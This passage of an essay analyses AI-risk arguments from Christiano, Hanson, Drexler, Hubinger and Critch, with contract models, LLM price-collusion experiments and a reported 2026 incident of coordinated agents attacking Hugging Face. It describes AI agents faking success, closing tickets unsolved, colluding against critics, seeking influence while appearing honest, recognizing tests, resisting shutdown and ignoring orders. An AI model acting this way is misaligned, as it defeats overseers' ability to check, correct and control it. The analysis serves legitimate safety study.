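Christiano's examples suggest why the errors might instead be in the same direction. Several of his measures depend on what people believe about their situation, including their sense of security, their satisfaction and their impression that lawmakers are dealing with problems. A service can improve any of these by making people feel that things are going well, which would make them less likely to notice the failures of all the other services. For example, hiding a rise in crime also makes it harder to see that a new law has failed.

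This is the best support for the argument, but it applies much more to some services than others. If a bridge collapses or a medicine doesn't work, people find out however good the advertising was. A proof-checking service has a measure that is very close to the real goal. The argument is most convincing for advice, news, entertainment and government, where people judge the service largely by how it makes them see the world. Those services also affect whether people can correct the other services.

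Christiano told Filan that even people who noticed the problem would find it hard to take work back from AI. They might have no comparably efficient alternative, so everyone would have to agree to give up the benefits together, and AI systems doing most of the world's work could prevent the change. The second obstacle assumes that the systems want something for themselves, and bounded services don't. A service that optimizes a bad measure wouldn't resist being switched off, but its owner might object because of the lost profits, or its customers because they like what it tells them.

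## Do smarter agents leave their principals worse off?

People often depend on someone whose work they can't fully observe. Economists call the party who wants something done the principal and the party hired to do it the agent. A patient who can't judge her surgeon and a shareholder who never sees the chief executive at work both have an agency problem. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that Christiano's scenario is also an agency problem, and that nothing in the research on such problems suggests that they lead to catastrophe.

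### Hanson's argument

A principal has to cover the cost of an agent's work. The agent may also earn an agency rent, which is whatever it gets above that cost because the principal can't see everything it knows and does. Separately, the principal may get less of what she wanted, which Hanson calls agency failure.

Hanson found it plausible that the losses from agency problems and the gains people keep both grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI lets people do twice as much, they would lose about twice as much to agency problems but also keep about twice as much. He read Christiano as claiming that the losses would grow so much faster than the gains that people would end up disastrously worse off. Hanson knew of no support for this claim in the academic literature, although Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers with the keyword "principal-agent".

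He added that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet these agents typically earn modest rents. Hanson's list of things that make agency harder doesn't include intelligence. Principals have more trouble when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy or depend heavily on luck, and when either side is impatient or risk-averse. Agency is also harder when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, and when principals can threaten more extreme outcomes.

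Hanson asks readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that choosing a more capable adviser leaves the child worse off on average, and suspects the opposite. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different should explain why.

The point about perfectly rational agents is weaker than it sounds, because the principals in these models are usually perfectly rational too. The agent also can't come up with new actions. It only picks the best of those the economist has written down, which are often just "work" and "don't work".

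### A contract with hidden effort

Suppose a project pays the principal 100 if it succeeds. It has an 80% chance of success if the agent works and a 40% chance if it doesn't, and working costs the agent 12. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, so she pays an amount *w* for success and nothing for failure. The agent will work only if

0.8*w* − 12 ≥ 0.4*w*,

which means she must offer at least 30. The agent then expects 0.8 × 30 = 24 and keeps a rent of 12 after the cost of working. The principal expects 0.8 × 70 = 56. If she could watch the agent, she would pay 12 for the work and keep 68, so the agent's rent is exactly what hidden effort costs her.

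The table shows what happens when the stakes rise or the agent becomes more capable.

| Case | Chance of success with work | Chance without work | Pay for success | Agent's rent | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original contract | 80% | 40% | 30 | 12 | 56 |
| Project value and cost of work both doubled | 80% | 40% | 60 | 24 | 112 |
| Agent that does better work | 95% | 40% | 21.8 | 8.7 | 74.3 |
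| Agent that often succeeds without trying | 95% | 75% | 0 | 0 | 75 |

Doubling the stakes doubles every amount, as Hanson says. Better work lowers the rent, because success becomes stronger evidence that the agent worked. In the last row, the principal would have to offer 60 to make the agent work, which would leave her only 38. She does better to pay nothing and accept what the agent achieves without trying.

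The agent earns a rent because it has nothing to lose. If it had to pay 12 up front for the job, it would still work but only break even, and the principal would get the full 68. A fine for failure could do the same. In this model, a principal who can threaten more is better off, contrary to that item on Hanson's list.

### When the agent can fake success

Suppose the agent can make a failed project look successful. It can then collect 30 without working, which is better than the 12 it would gain from honest work. The project still succeeds 40% of the time by luck, so on average the principal receives 40, pays 30 and is left with 10. If the agent can also keep the proceeds, she loses 30.

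The principal could try to check the results. Suppose her checks catch a fraction *c* of faked successes, and an agent she catches gets nothing. An agent that works can also fake success if the project fails, so it gets paid with probability 0.8 + 0.2(1 − *c*). An agent that doesn't work gets paid with probability 0.4 + 0.6(1 − *c*). Working raises that probability by only 0.4*c*, so the principal must offer 30/*c*.

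| Faked successes caught | Pay for success | Agent's rent | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 12 | 56 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 15.3 | 52.7 |
| 70% | 42.9 | 24.9 | 43.1 |
| 50% | 60 | 42 | 26 |

If the principal catches fewer than about 65% of fakes, she does better to pay nothing and accept an expected 40. Poor checks therefore can't leave her with less than an expected 40, as long as she knows how poor they are and the agent can't take the proceeds. If she thinks she catches 90% but catches only 50%, she offers 33.3, the agent doesn't work, and she gets about 17 instead of the 52.7 she expected.

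A smarter agent is good for the principal if she can verify results, enforce the contract and walk away from a bad deal. Hanson assumes that greater intelligence leaves these protections roughly unchanged. People who fear AI tend to expect the protections to weaken, because a more capable system may be better at faking success and harder to do without.

### Advisers who took the throne

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong answered Hanson's example of the rich child with cases from history. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his "protector", Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. No court could stop these advisers from keeping what they took. Armstrong argued that economists study agents in places where strong institutions punish the worst behaviour,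 so Hanson's conclusion depends on whether institutions or rivals can restrain AI too.

The cases of child rulers deposed by their advisers show that an agent can gain far more than an ordinary rent when nobody can enforce the bargain. They don't show that clever advisers are especially dangerous. One reader noted that advisers have deposed plenty of adult rulers too, and if they did so just as often, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser may not matter much.

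Another reader thought Hanson had asked whether AI agents would be dangerous *on average*, whereas Christiano worried that at least one powerful AI would be. More capable agents could produce larger successes and failures, which would improve the average outcome but also make a disaster more likely.

Capable agents may also get into situations that their principals would never have faced. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a principal should therefore compare how well she would handle the problems she would face with how well the agent would handle the problems it would face. For example, a brilliant steward might run the palace kitchens better than a steward who can do nothing else but, unlike him, might also persuade the young king to invade a neighbour and lose the war.

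### What Christiano meant

In 2020 the researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents. He said it didn't. He thought ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, giving humans a powerful competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would lose some influence over the future even as their wealth grew, and a later conflict could leave them worse off in every way.

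Most of the harm would therefore come after the job, when AI systems used what they had earned, and a contract model covers only the job. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable given the wording of Christiano's essay, which does suggest that life gets worse. With the clarification, though, Hanson and Christiano disagree much less than they first seemed to. Hanson had set aside the prospect of AIs owning most capital as a well-known concern that wasn't Christiano's, but it is a large part of what Christiano fears.

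Carlier and Davidson also questioned how much we can learn about AI from the literature. They searched extensively and asked specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Almost all the models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. In an example from Stuart Russell, people tell an AI to reverse ocean acidification, and it invents a catalyst that works very quickly but uses up a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. We can't estimate how likely such surprises are from a model in which the principal already knows about the catalyst.

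The economist Daniel Garrett said that anyone could easily write a model in which an unaware principal rewards an agent for killing everyone. The result follows so directly from assuming an unaware principal that economists have had little reason to study it. He warned against concluding from the literature that such incentives can't occur.

Hanson replied that thousands of critiques claim economic theory can't be trusted because its assumptions are unproven and its conclusions sensitive to them, and that the same complaint would apply to theory in any field. He argued that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had plenty of reason to fill the gap if models without unawareness missed a large part of real agency problems. When Carlier and Davidson repeated that such models teach little because their conclusions are obvious, he answered that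 supply and demand is also simple but still useful. He also stressed that he had only placed the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different.

Hanson is right that unrealistic assumptions alone don't justify ignoring a literature, but Carlier and Davidson objected to particular assumptions that don't hold in the feared scenarios. The literature is good evidence against the idea that ordinary rents explode as agents improve, but much weaker evidence about actions that no principal has thought of.

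### Who collects the rent from an AI service

Carlier and Davidson noted that an AI which people switch off after each job can do little to keep rents for later. One reader of their analysis guessed that the AIs that earn rents might mostly be unified agents, and the ones that don't might mostly be CAIS services. The company that runs a bounded service collects the rent.

The hidden effort may then be the company's too. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that most humans dislike work, whereas developers might be able to design AI agents that don't shirk. But someone still has to pay for computing. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers AI agents whose clients pay by the token, a small unit of text. Paying by the token rewards needlessly long answers and overthinking, and gives the provider a reason to switch secretly to a cheaper model. In the contract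 above, "working" could mean running the expensive model and "not working" running the cheap one.

This version of the problem looks manageable. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds that an inspection revealing which model the provider used removes the hidden choice completely, if the client can afford it. In one of the paper's scenarios, larger sets of tests reduced the provider's gain. In another, inspection could increase that gain, because the expensive model became worth buying once the client could confirm that she was getting it.

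Controlling the AI itself is harder. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual legal and economic remedies will work on AI agents. People may be unable to follow an agent that works at superhuman speed, or to judge work they delegated because they couldn't do it themselves. Fines and prison don't deter a system that values neither money nor freedom, and it may be very costly to stop using it once an important operation depends on it. Developers could make AI agents care about their own finances, but that would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Better incentives also won't fix the many failures that come from incompetence, such as a customer service agent misstating a company's policy in an unfamiliar case.

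*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) agrees that incentive pay "has no purchase" on AI agents. Its example is an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly, which closes them without solving the problems. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. It counts a contract as an incentive only if the terms can change the agent's behaviour, and proposes measuring how strongly they do.

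An AI agent can also fail its principal without gaining anything. In an early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, Phelps and Ranson (2023) found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) studies personal agents that recommend more expensive options to users they infer to be wealthy, even when the user has asked them not to. The paper does not assume that the agents have intentions or goals. The user overpays but the agent earns no rent, so measuring rents alone would miss this agency failure.

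### Rivals and subcontractors

A world of services should help by giving clients many suppliers to choose from, since Hanson's list includes agents who are hard to replace. But price competition alone doesn't remove the rent in the contract above. Suppose a rival offers to do the job for 25 instead of 30. It would expect to gain 8 by working and 10 by not working, so it wouldn't work, and the principal would be wise to refuse the offer.

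Competition between agents can eliminate the rent if they have something to lose, such as a deposit or a valuable reputation. A company can offer both, but an AI agent without property or a lasting identity can offer neither. Hadfield and Koh discuss requiring people to register each agent to a person or firm that is responsible for what it does, or making agents legal persons with assets that a court can seize. Registration fits bounded services better, because it doesn't require them to own anything.

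Comparing suppliers' work may help a client more than making them compete on price. She can give two services the same job and investigate when their answers differ. If this raised the share of fakes she caught from 70% to 90%, the rent would fall from about 25 to 15. The benefit is much smaller if both services run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh warn that errors by copies of one agent may not average out across an economy. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

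Dividing work among services also creates links that the client can't see. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) compares a supervising AI that delegates to specialized ones with a principal hiring agents. The contract above shows what an extra link can cost. Suppose the principal hires a contractor that passes all the work to a subcontractor. The contractor must promise the subcontractor 30 for success to make it work. But the contractor could also promise nothing, and keep the whole payment if the project happens to succeed. It will pay for real work only if

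0.8(*w* − 30) ≥ 0.4*w*,

so the principal must now offer 60. The contractor gains 24, the subcontractor gains 12, and the principal keeps 32, which is less than the 40 she could get by paying nothing. If she could see and enforce the contractor's deal with the subcontractor, she could insist on the payment of 30 and get back nearly all of the original 56.

The law already limits such chains among humans. According to Kolt, an agent can usually appoint a subagent only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach her. He asks whether an AI subagent should have to report only to the AI that appointed it or also to the human, who may know far less about the work. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), a person who chooses the first AI agent carelessly may be liable for negligent selection, but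 once that agent chooses others, courts are more likely to ask whether the person supervised it properly. This gives principals a reason to find out which agents are doing the work, though they may need another AI's help to do so.

A client who is satisfied with her own agent may still be exposing other people to risk. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms' AI agents pursue both profit and a score they can earn from an unauthorized task. If agents divert computing capacity to that task, firms have fewer useful AI services and want fewer workers. Wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so agents have a reason to return to it.

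Diversion also raises the chance of a shared disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. The disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores, so a greater risk makes useful work less attractive and encourages more diversion. The economy can settle at a low level of diversion or, under some conditions, a high one. Firms may also buy too much AI, because each ignores how its purchases add to the shared risk.

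Checking helps less than a single firm would expect, because when every firm spends more on it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can still make people better off. To estimate the size of the problem, Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values. The models' central answers implied little diversion and only one stable outcome, while their more pessimistic scenarios implied much larger losses. Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory.

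## Can separate AI services come to act together?

A client who asks one AI service to check another relies on the two not acting together. Drexler does too, because he wants some services to propose plans and others to criticize them. If the critics share the proposers' aims or make the same mistakes, their approval is very weak evidence that a plan is good.

Services can act together in at least four ways:

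| Kind of joint behaviour | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate collusion | A code-reviewing service finds a security flaw and doesn't report it, because the service that wrote the code returns the favour | Hide who wrote the code and see whether the reviewer now reports the flaw |
| Tacit coordination | Two shops' pricing services keep prices high without exchanging a message | Make one shop cut its price and see whether the other retaliates |
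| Emergent agent-like behaviour | One service advertises a product, another funds whatever is popular, and a third repairs whatever breaks, so the product is hard to shut down although no service has that goal | Block one way of keeping the product going and see whether the whole system finds another |
| Correlated failure | Three diagnostic services that use the same model all overlook the same rare disease | Run them in complete isolation and see whether they still make the same mistake |

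A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about another. For example, cutting off communication makes deliberate collusion much harder but has no effect on correlated failure.

### Why a set of services is not one agent

People discussing AI safety often assumed that a system of rational AI agents would behave like one larger agent. Drexler thought the case for this was extremely weak. He started from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a score.

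The theorem's condition is easy to meet, because a system that acts only once or not at all can't make inconsistent choices. A superintelligent translator could also meet it without pursuing any outcome beyond the text it is translating.

A set of AI services need not maximize anything as a whole, even if each service does. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and rational agents can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available one. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market in which four sellers with the same costs set prices at the same time in every round. If they compete, each charges about 1.33 and earns 0.08 a round. A single owner of all four would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 on each product. But the high price is hard to maintain, because a seller that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34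 and leaves each rival with 0.08.

Four competing sellers give up the extra profit that a single agent would keep. Their failure to cooperate is good for the customer, and Drexler similarly regards competition among AI services as useful to the client. He adds that a client can talk to one service without the others, or go to its competitor. Modeling the services as one agent ignores these options.

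The argument refutes the claim that services *must* behave as one agent, but they still might. Drexler notes that evolution produced powerful agents from simpler creatures, and says the unintended emergence of problematic agents "must be a real concern". He also warns that coupled services could develop risky agent-like behaviour. He wants research on how to design stable, transparent systems and on what unintended agents might be like. He expects small, perverse interactions between services to be routine, which would give researchers experience with the problem before it became serious.

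### Conditions that make collusion fragile

Drexler's discussion of collusion concerns oracles, AI systems that answer questions. Suppose people can't trust any single superintelligent oracle. They might still trust a group in which some oracles propose answers and others look for faults, unless the oracles collude to deceive them. Drexler thinks people can prevent this through design choices that engineers would have good reasons to make anyway:

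| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Get competing answers from several systems |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins the plan | Use several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Set proposers and critics against one another |
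| Repeated decisions that everyone can see | Single decisions that are mostly hidden | Use fixed systems with no memory of earlier questions |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Participants don't know much about the situation | Give each system only the information its task requires |

Suppose a deceptive answer succeeds only if no critic exposes it, and each critic independently has a 20% chance of doing so. The deception succeeds 80% of the time against one critic, 11% against ten, and about once in 70,000 attempts against fifty. But if the critics are copies that always respond the same way, it succeeds 80% of the time no matter how many there are. This is why Drexler calls diversity "essential" for independent checks.

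He also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems infer that others like themselves exist and decide to cooperate without communicating. He answers that systems this capable would also infer that they face critics unlike themselves and that deception is risky. This is a good answer if such critics exist, but developers who have built all their systems alike would not have this protection.

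Drexler found support in Christiano, who wrote in 2015 that the argument that AI systems would reliably collude "makes a lot of implicit assumptions". Christiano said he couldn't assess the argument until someone made those assumptions explicit.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high

Oracles can work in isolation, but sellers need to see what their rivals charge, and usually compete with the same ones every day. Markets therefore tend to have several of the conditions that Drexler says make collusion easier.

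In the four-seller market, a seller gains about 0.14 in one round by undercutting the others. If the others retaliate with competitive prices, it then earns 0.12 less per round than it did at the high price, so two rounds of retaliation more than cancel the gain. A seller that expects this has a reason to keep its price high, even if nobody proposes a deal.

Simple algorithms can learn to coordinate prices. Lee describes a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues with Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Two programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, to punish price cuts, and to return to the high price afterwards. Other researchers have shown that prices can also look collusive when algorithms explore too few alternatives, so high prices alone are weak evidence of coordination.

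There is also some evidence from real markets. According to Lee, a 2024 study of German petrol stations found that profit margins in local markets with two stations rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the interaction between the programs mattered.

Q-learning programs need long and costly training before they price well, so some people doubted that businesses would use them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) showed that language models don't need this training. They told two agents to maximize long-run profit, without suggesting collusion or mentioning that the competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

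Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first produced near-monopoly profits.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether concern about price wars was part of the cause. They reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, taken from another run. The agents then set substantially higher prices than they had without the change. The main results also held for GPT-5.2 and for markets where the two firms used different kinds of agent.

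Lee tested the effect of diversity in more detail, using inexpensive versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek in the four-seller market. The experiment covered eleven combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each. Lee measured the result with an index:

collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a single owner would. It reached 0.79 in markets with only Claude agents, 0.72 with only Gemini and 0.24 with only DeepSeek. GPT agents captured none of the extra profit because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which drove customers away.

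On average, Lee found no significant difference in collusion between mixed-model and same-model markets. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than their agents' same-model markets, because Gemini started with high prices and kept them high. Markets with Claude were less collusive, because Claude followed its rivals' prices down. Only the market with one agent of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average same-model market.

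These results support most of Drexler's list, since the markets had few sellers, visible prices and repeated decisions. They also suggest that diversity does little to prevent coordination while those other conditions remain. The agents were small models with their reasoning set to the minimum, so more capable ones might behave differently. Tacit coordination of this kind benefits the companies that own the services at their customers' expense, and it doesn't require the services to have goals of their own.

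### When services are near copies

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AI systems would probably be very similar to one another. Because training is expensive, developers would run many copies of each system, and most other organizations would license one instead of training their own. Rivals that did train their own would imitate the method that had already worked, to avoid an expensive failure. Hubinger expected this similarity even in a world like Drexler's, where developers would create most new services by fine-tuning existing ones.

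He concluded that AI systems would all be aligned to about the same degree. If they were misaligned, they could easily coordinate and wait for a moment when they could all turn on people at once. People might then never get a warning from one system that acted too early.

This would remove much of the diversity that Drexler wants, but developers could still use the rest of his list. Two copies of a model can have opposed roles and different information, and neither needs to remember earlier questions.

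A reader of Hubinger's argument thought systems with the same basic design could still differ in alignment if developers fine-tuned them on different data. The reader also noted that humans are very similar and still often fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems can conflict if each has a goal of getting something for itself. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system would mostly determine which task it did, without changing whether it was really trying to do it.

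Lee's experiment counts somewhat against Hubinger's prediction, because models from different companies behaved very differently when given the same instructions. Models seem to be more alike in their mistakes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on the risks of using many similar AI systems, cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Errors were most correlated among the largest and most accurate models, and they were still correlated between models from different companies.

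Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which could mislead even very different systems. The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong together. But it gives clients good reason not to treat a second model as a fully independent check.

Suppose three services check software, and each overlooks 10% of the flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three overlook only 0.1% of the flaws. If half of the flaws each one overlooks are in a blind spot they all share, all three overlook about 5%, or fifty times as many. Adding ten more services with the same blind spot can't bring the figure below 5%. Adding components helps only with faults that some of them can detect, which limits Drexler's argument that larger numbers of untrustworthy components could make a system safer.

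Correlated failure is also hard to notice, because systems that make the same mistake appear to confirm each other. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign. It also suggests combining AI checks with human review and rule-based tests.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a large real case of agents acting together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Such explicit coordination is a more serious problem for Drexler than high prices. The attack also shows that developers can't assume agents are isolated just because they intended them to be.

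However, the agents ran on a few models, and many shared an objective, so they lacked the diversity that Drexler recommends. They also had tools and could work for a long time. A translation service has far less opportunity to find or help other services, so the incident is weak evidence about services of that kind. It is more relevant to services that carry out long technical jobs, even if each job has a definite end.

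### Influence-seeking in a distributed economy

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes how AI systems could cause a catastrophe without first agreeing to do so. Training keeps whatever systems score well. Once systems understand the world well enough, these will include some that seek influence, because performing well is a good way to gain it. Their scores then look the same as those of systems that are simply trying to do the job.

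Christiano didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. It might be common, because influence is useful for many different goals and the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes successful systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost all the time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

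Influence-seeking would also be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain influence. To detect a system that only seems honest, a screener needs to understand something the system doesn't. People may eventually have to leave the screening to AI, and the screening systems could become influence-seeking in the same way.

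Dividing AI into services can help by avoiding end-to-end training. Christiano says this may prevent some influence-seeking, because people understand the resulting systems better. But once influence-seeking systems exist, he thinks a "messy distributed world" gives them more opportunities. Influence-seeking also doesn't have to arise inside a single model. Engineers could produce it by repeatedly adjusting an automated company and keeping whatever makes it more successful.

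Drexler noticed that software is less likely to be scrapped if it provides a valuable service, and that services that sell well acquire more resources. He called these tendencies tropisms, after movements such as a plant's growth towards light. He thought it would be a mistake to infer from them that a whole economy of services had goals of its own.

Neither author compares tropisms with influence-seeking, but the difference is important. A tropism, such as a plant's growth towards light, continues whether or not anyone is watching, while an influence-seeking system is useful only as long as usefulness brings it influence. To tell them apart, developers would need to test whether a system behaves differently when it has more to gain from misbehaving. A capable system might recognize the test, a difficulty Christiano also expects with screening.

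He predicts some visible failures along the way. An automated company might run off with its customers' money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources to avoid being shut down. People would probably correct the small failures, but they might then never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them depend less on AI.

Eventually, society might be unable to recover if many automated systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then have more to gain from controlling what was left after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expects the trigger to be a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, creating conditions that other systems were not trained for. Some of these other systems would then fail too, and frightened people would make further mistakes.

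A simple formula shows why the timing matters. If each failure causes an average of *r* further failures, and *r* is less than one, then

total failures = initial failures ÷ (1 − *r*)

Ten initial failures lead to a total of 20 if *r* is 0.5 and 100 if *r* is 0.9. Once *r* reaches one, the formula no longer gives a finite total. A crisis can raise *r* by using up spare staff and backup equipment, so a shock that people could normally contain might spread much further.

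Measures against collusion offer only partial protection here, because systems that never communicate can all respond to the same crisis. Bounded services could still fail in a cascade, but a service that keeps no resources and stops after each job is poorly placed to exploit the damage, and people could rebuild afterwards. Christiano's scenario differs from an ordinary breakdown because powerful influence-seeking systems remain and people can't get rid of them. That is easier to imagine for automated companies, police forces and armies, which run continuously and control resources. He adds that it could happen even without visible destruction, if military leaders gave an order and found that the automated system ignored it.

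## Processes that continue whoever carries them out

Christiano's cascade leaves people powerless because some of the surviving systems seek influence. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes disasters that arise from the way many agents affect one another and can happen without any human or machine trying to take control.

His everyday example of a RAAP is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is *robust* because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is *agent-agnostic* because whoever is in front chooses the route and the people behind follow, so it hardly matters who leads.

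Critch suspects that correcting or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not stop a dangerous process, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all of them operate. Similarly, someone who wants to keep one friend away from a restaurant where a group plans to eat may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone.

### The Production Web

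In the first version of Critch's main story, technology companies sell software that advises managers. The software can also direct staff, so managers hand over most of their work to it, and companies that don't do this fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. One company develops similar software for engineers, which then improves the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who leave with generous payments.

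The companies provide people with many cheap goods, which makes it hard to object. Competition law is mainly concerned with whether consumers are better off, and they are. Because banks are too slow for them, the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies eventually use up the drinking water and the oxygen.

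Critch then retells the story with different agents doing different jobs:

| Version | Where automation starts | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Software that advises managers | Engineering follows, and the companies abandon the banks |
| Engineering first | Software that writes code from engineers' instructions | Management follows, and new software tells the coding software what to build |
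| Banks adapt | Management | Some banks automate and keep up. Regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones relax their rules or lose importance |
| Automated organizations | Free software that negotiates business deals by itself | Within 150 days, the new organizations have deals with almost every major company. In the second year, they start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories |

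In every version, automation increases, human control declines, and humanity dies out. Critch attributes this to a control loop, a mechanism that keeps returning a system to the same course, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Competition expands whatever produces faster and shrinks the rest. If management is hard to automate, companies can automate engineering first and use what they gain to automate management later.

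Critch warns against treating the loop as an agent with goals. He also thinks some RAAPs are good, and suggests that competition to find better ways of regulating AI could be one of them.

Critch's four stories explain the claim that a process is robust, but they aren't evidence for it, because he decided how each would end. One reader objected that nearly all of them assume that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. In practice, large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may resist changes.

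Critch's second type of process is a "flash war". Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other, officials read its reports and have public orders to retaliate. In both, a system malfunctions and everyone dies. Critch sees deterring major threats with major threats as the process common to both versions. Better sensors would make the accident less likely, but he also blames the countries' distrust of each other and their lack of a way to de-escalate.

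But it can matter a great deal who carries out the steps in this process. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. An automatic system would have held back only if its designers had planned for such a case. Deterrence is therefore less agent-agnostic than Critch suggests, at least while people have time to think.

### How fast selection works

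Suppose automated firms produce 1% of all output and other firms produce 99%. If each group grows at a steady rate, the automated firms will produce half of all output after

years = ln(99) ÷ ln[(1 + growth of automated firms) ÷ (1 + growth of other firms)].

| Case | Automated firms' growth | Other firms' growth | Years until automated firms produce half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest advantage | 20% a year | 10% a year | About 53 |
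| Large advantage | 100% a year | 10% a year | About 8 |
| Modest advantage, but a regulator once closes half of the automated firms | 20% a year | 10% a year | About 61 |
| Half the modest advantage | 15% a year | 10% a year | About 103 |

These results do not depend on which firm automates first. If that firm changes its mind, another with the same technology can take its place. Closing half of the automated firms delays the crossover by only eight years, whereas halving their growth advantage delays it by about fifty. These figures illustrate Critch's restaurant point that acting on the process can achieve more than acting on the agents.

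But firms that lose market share don't necessarily get smaller. In the first row, the other firms produce about 150 times as much after 53 years as they did at the start. People are in danger only if the automated firms stop serving them or take something people can't replace, such as farmland. Selection explains how automated firms could come to dominate the economy, but not why they would harm anyone.

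### The ascended economy

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Scott Alexander considered how an economy might stop serving people. He imagined one company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel, each accepting the other's product as payment. They could keep trading forever, filling the universe with steel and robots that nobody wants.

Alexander then argued against his own example. The first companies have to sell to humans, and later ones have to sell either to humans or to companies that sell to humans. Nobody would have reason to pay for a closed loop, so it could form only by accident. Humans should also remain the "stockholders of last resort", because if companies own other companies, someone has to own the company at the top.

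The accident he found most plausible was a gradual drift. A hundred companies might stand between a raw material and the person it finally serves, each wanting something slightly different from what the next one needs. If each company preserved 99% of the purpose passed to it, only about 37% of the original would remain after all hundred. If each preserved 99.9%, about 90% would remain.

This arithmetic assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, but customers often do. When people stop buying a car, its maker orders fewer batteries, and the battery company soon notices. Drift is more dangerous if the companies no longer need money from people, as happens once the Production Web can run without outside input.

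Alexander didn't expect an ascended economy, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. But he thought something like an ascended economy would result if AI improved gradually and Hanson's human-like ems never arrived.

### Would an aligned company do this?

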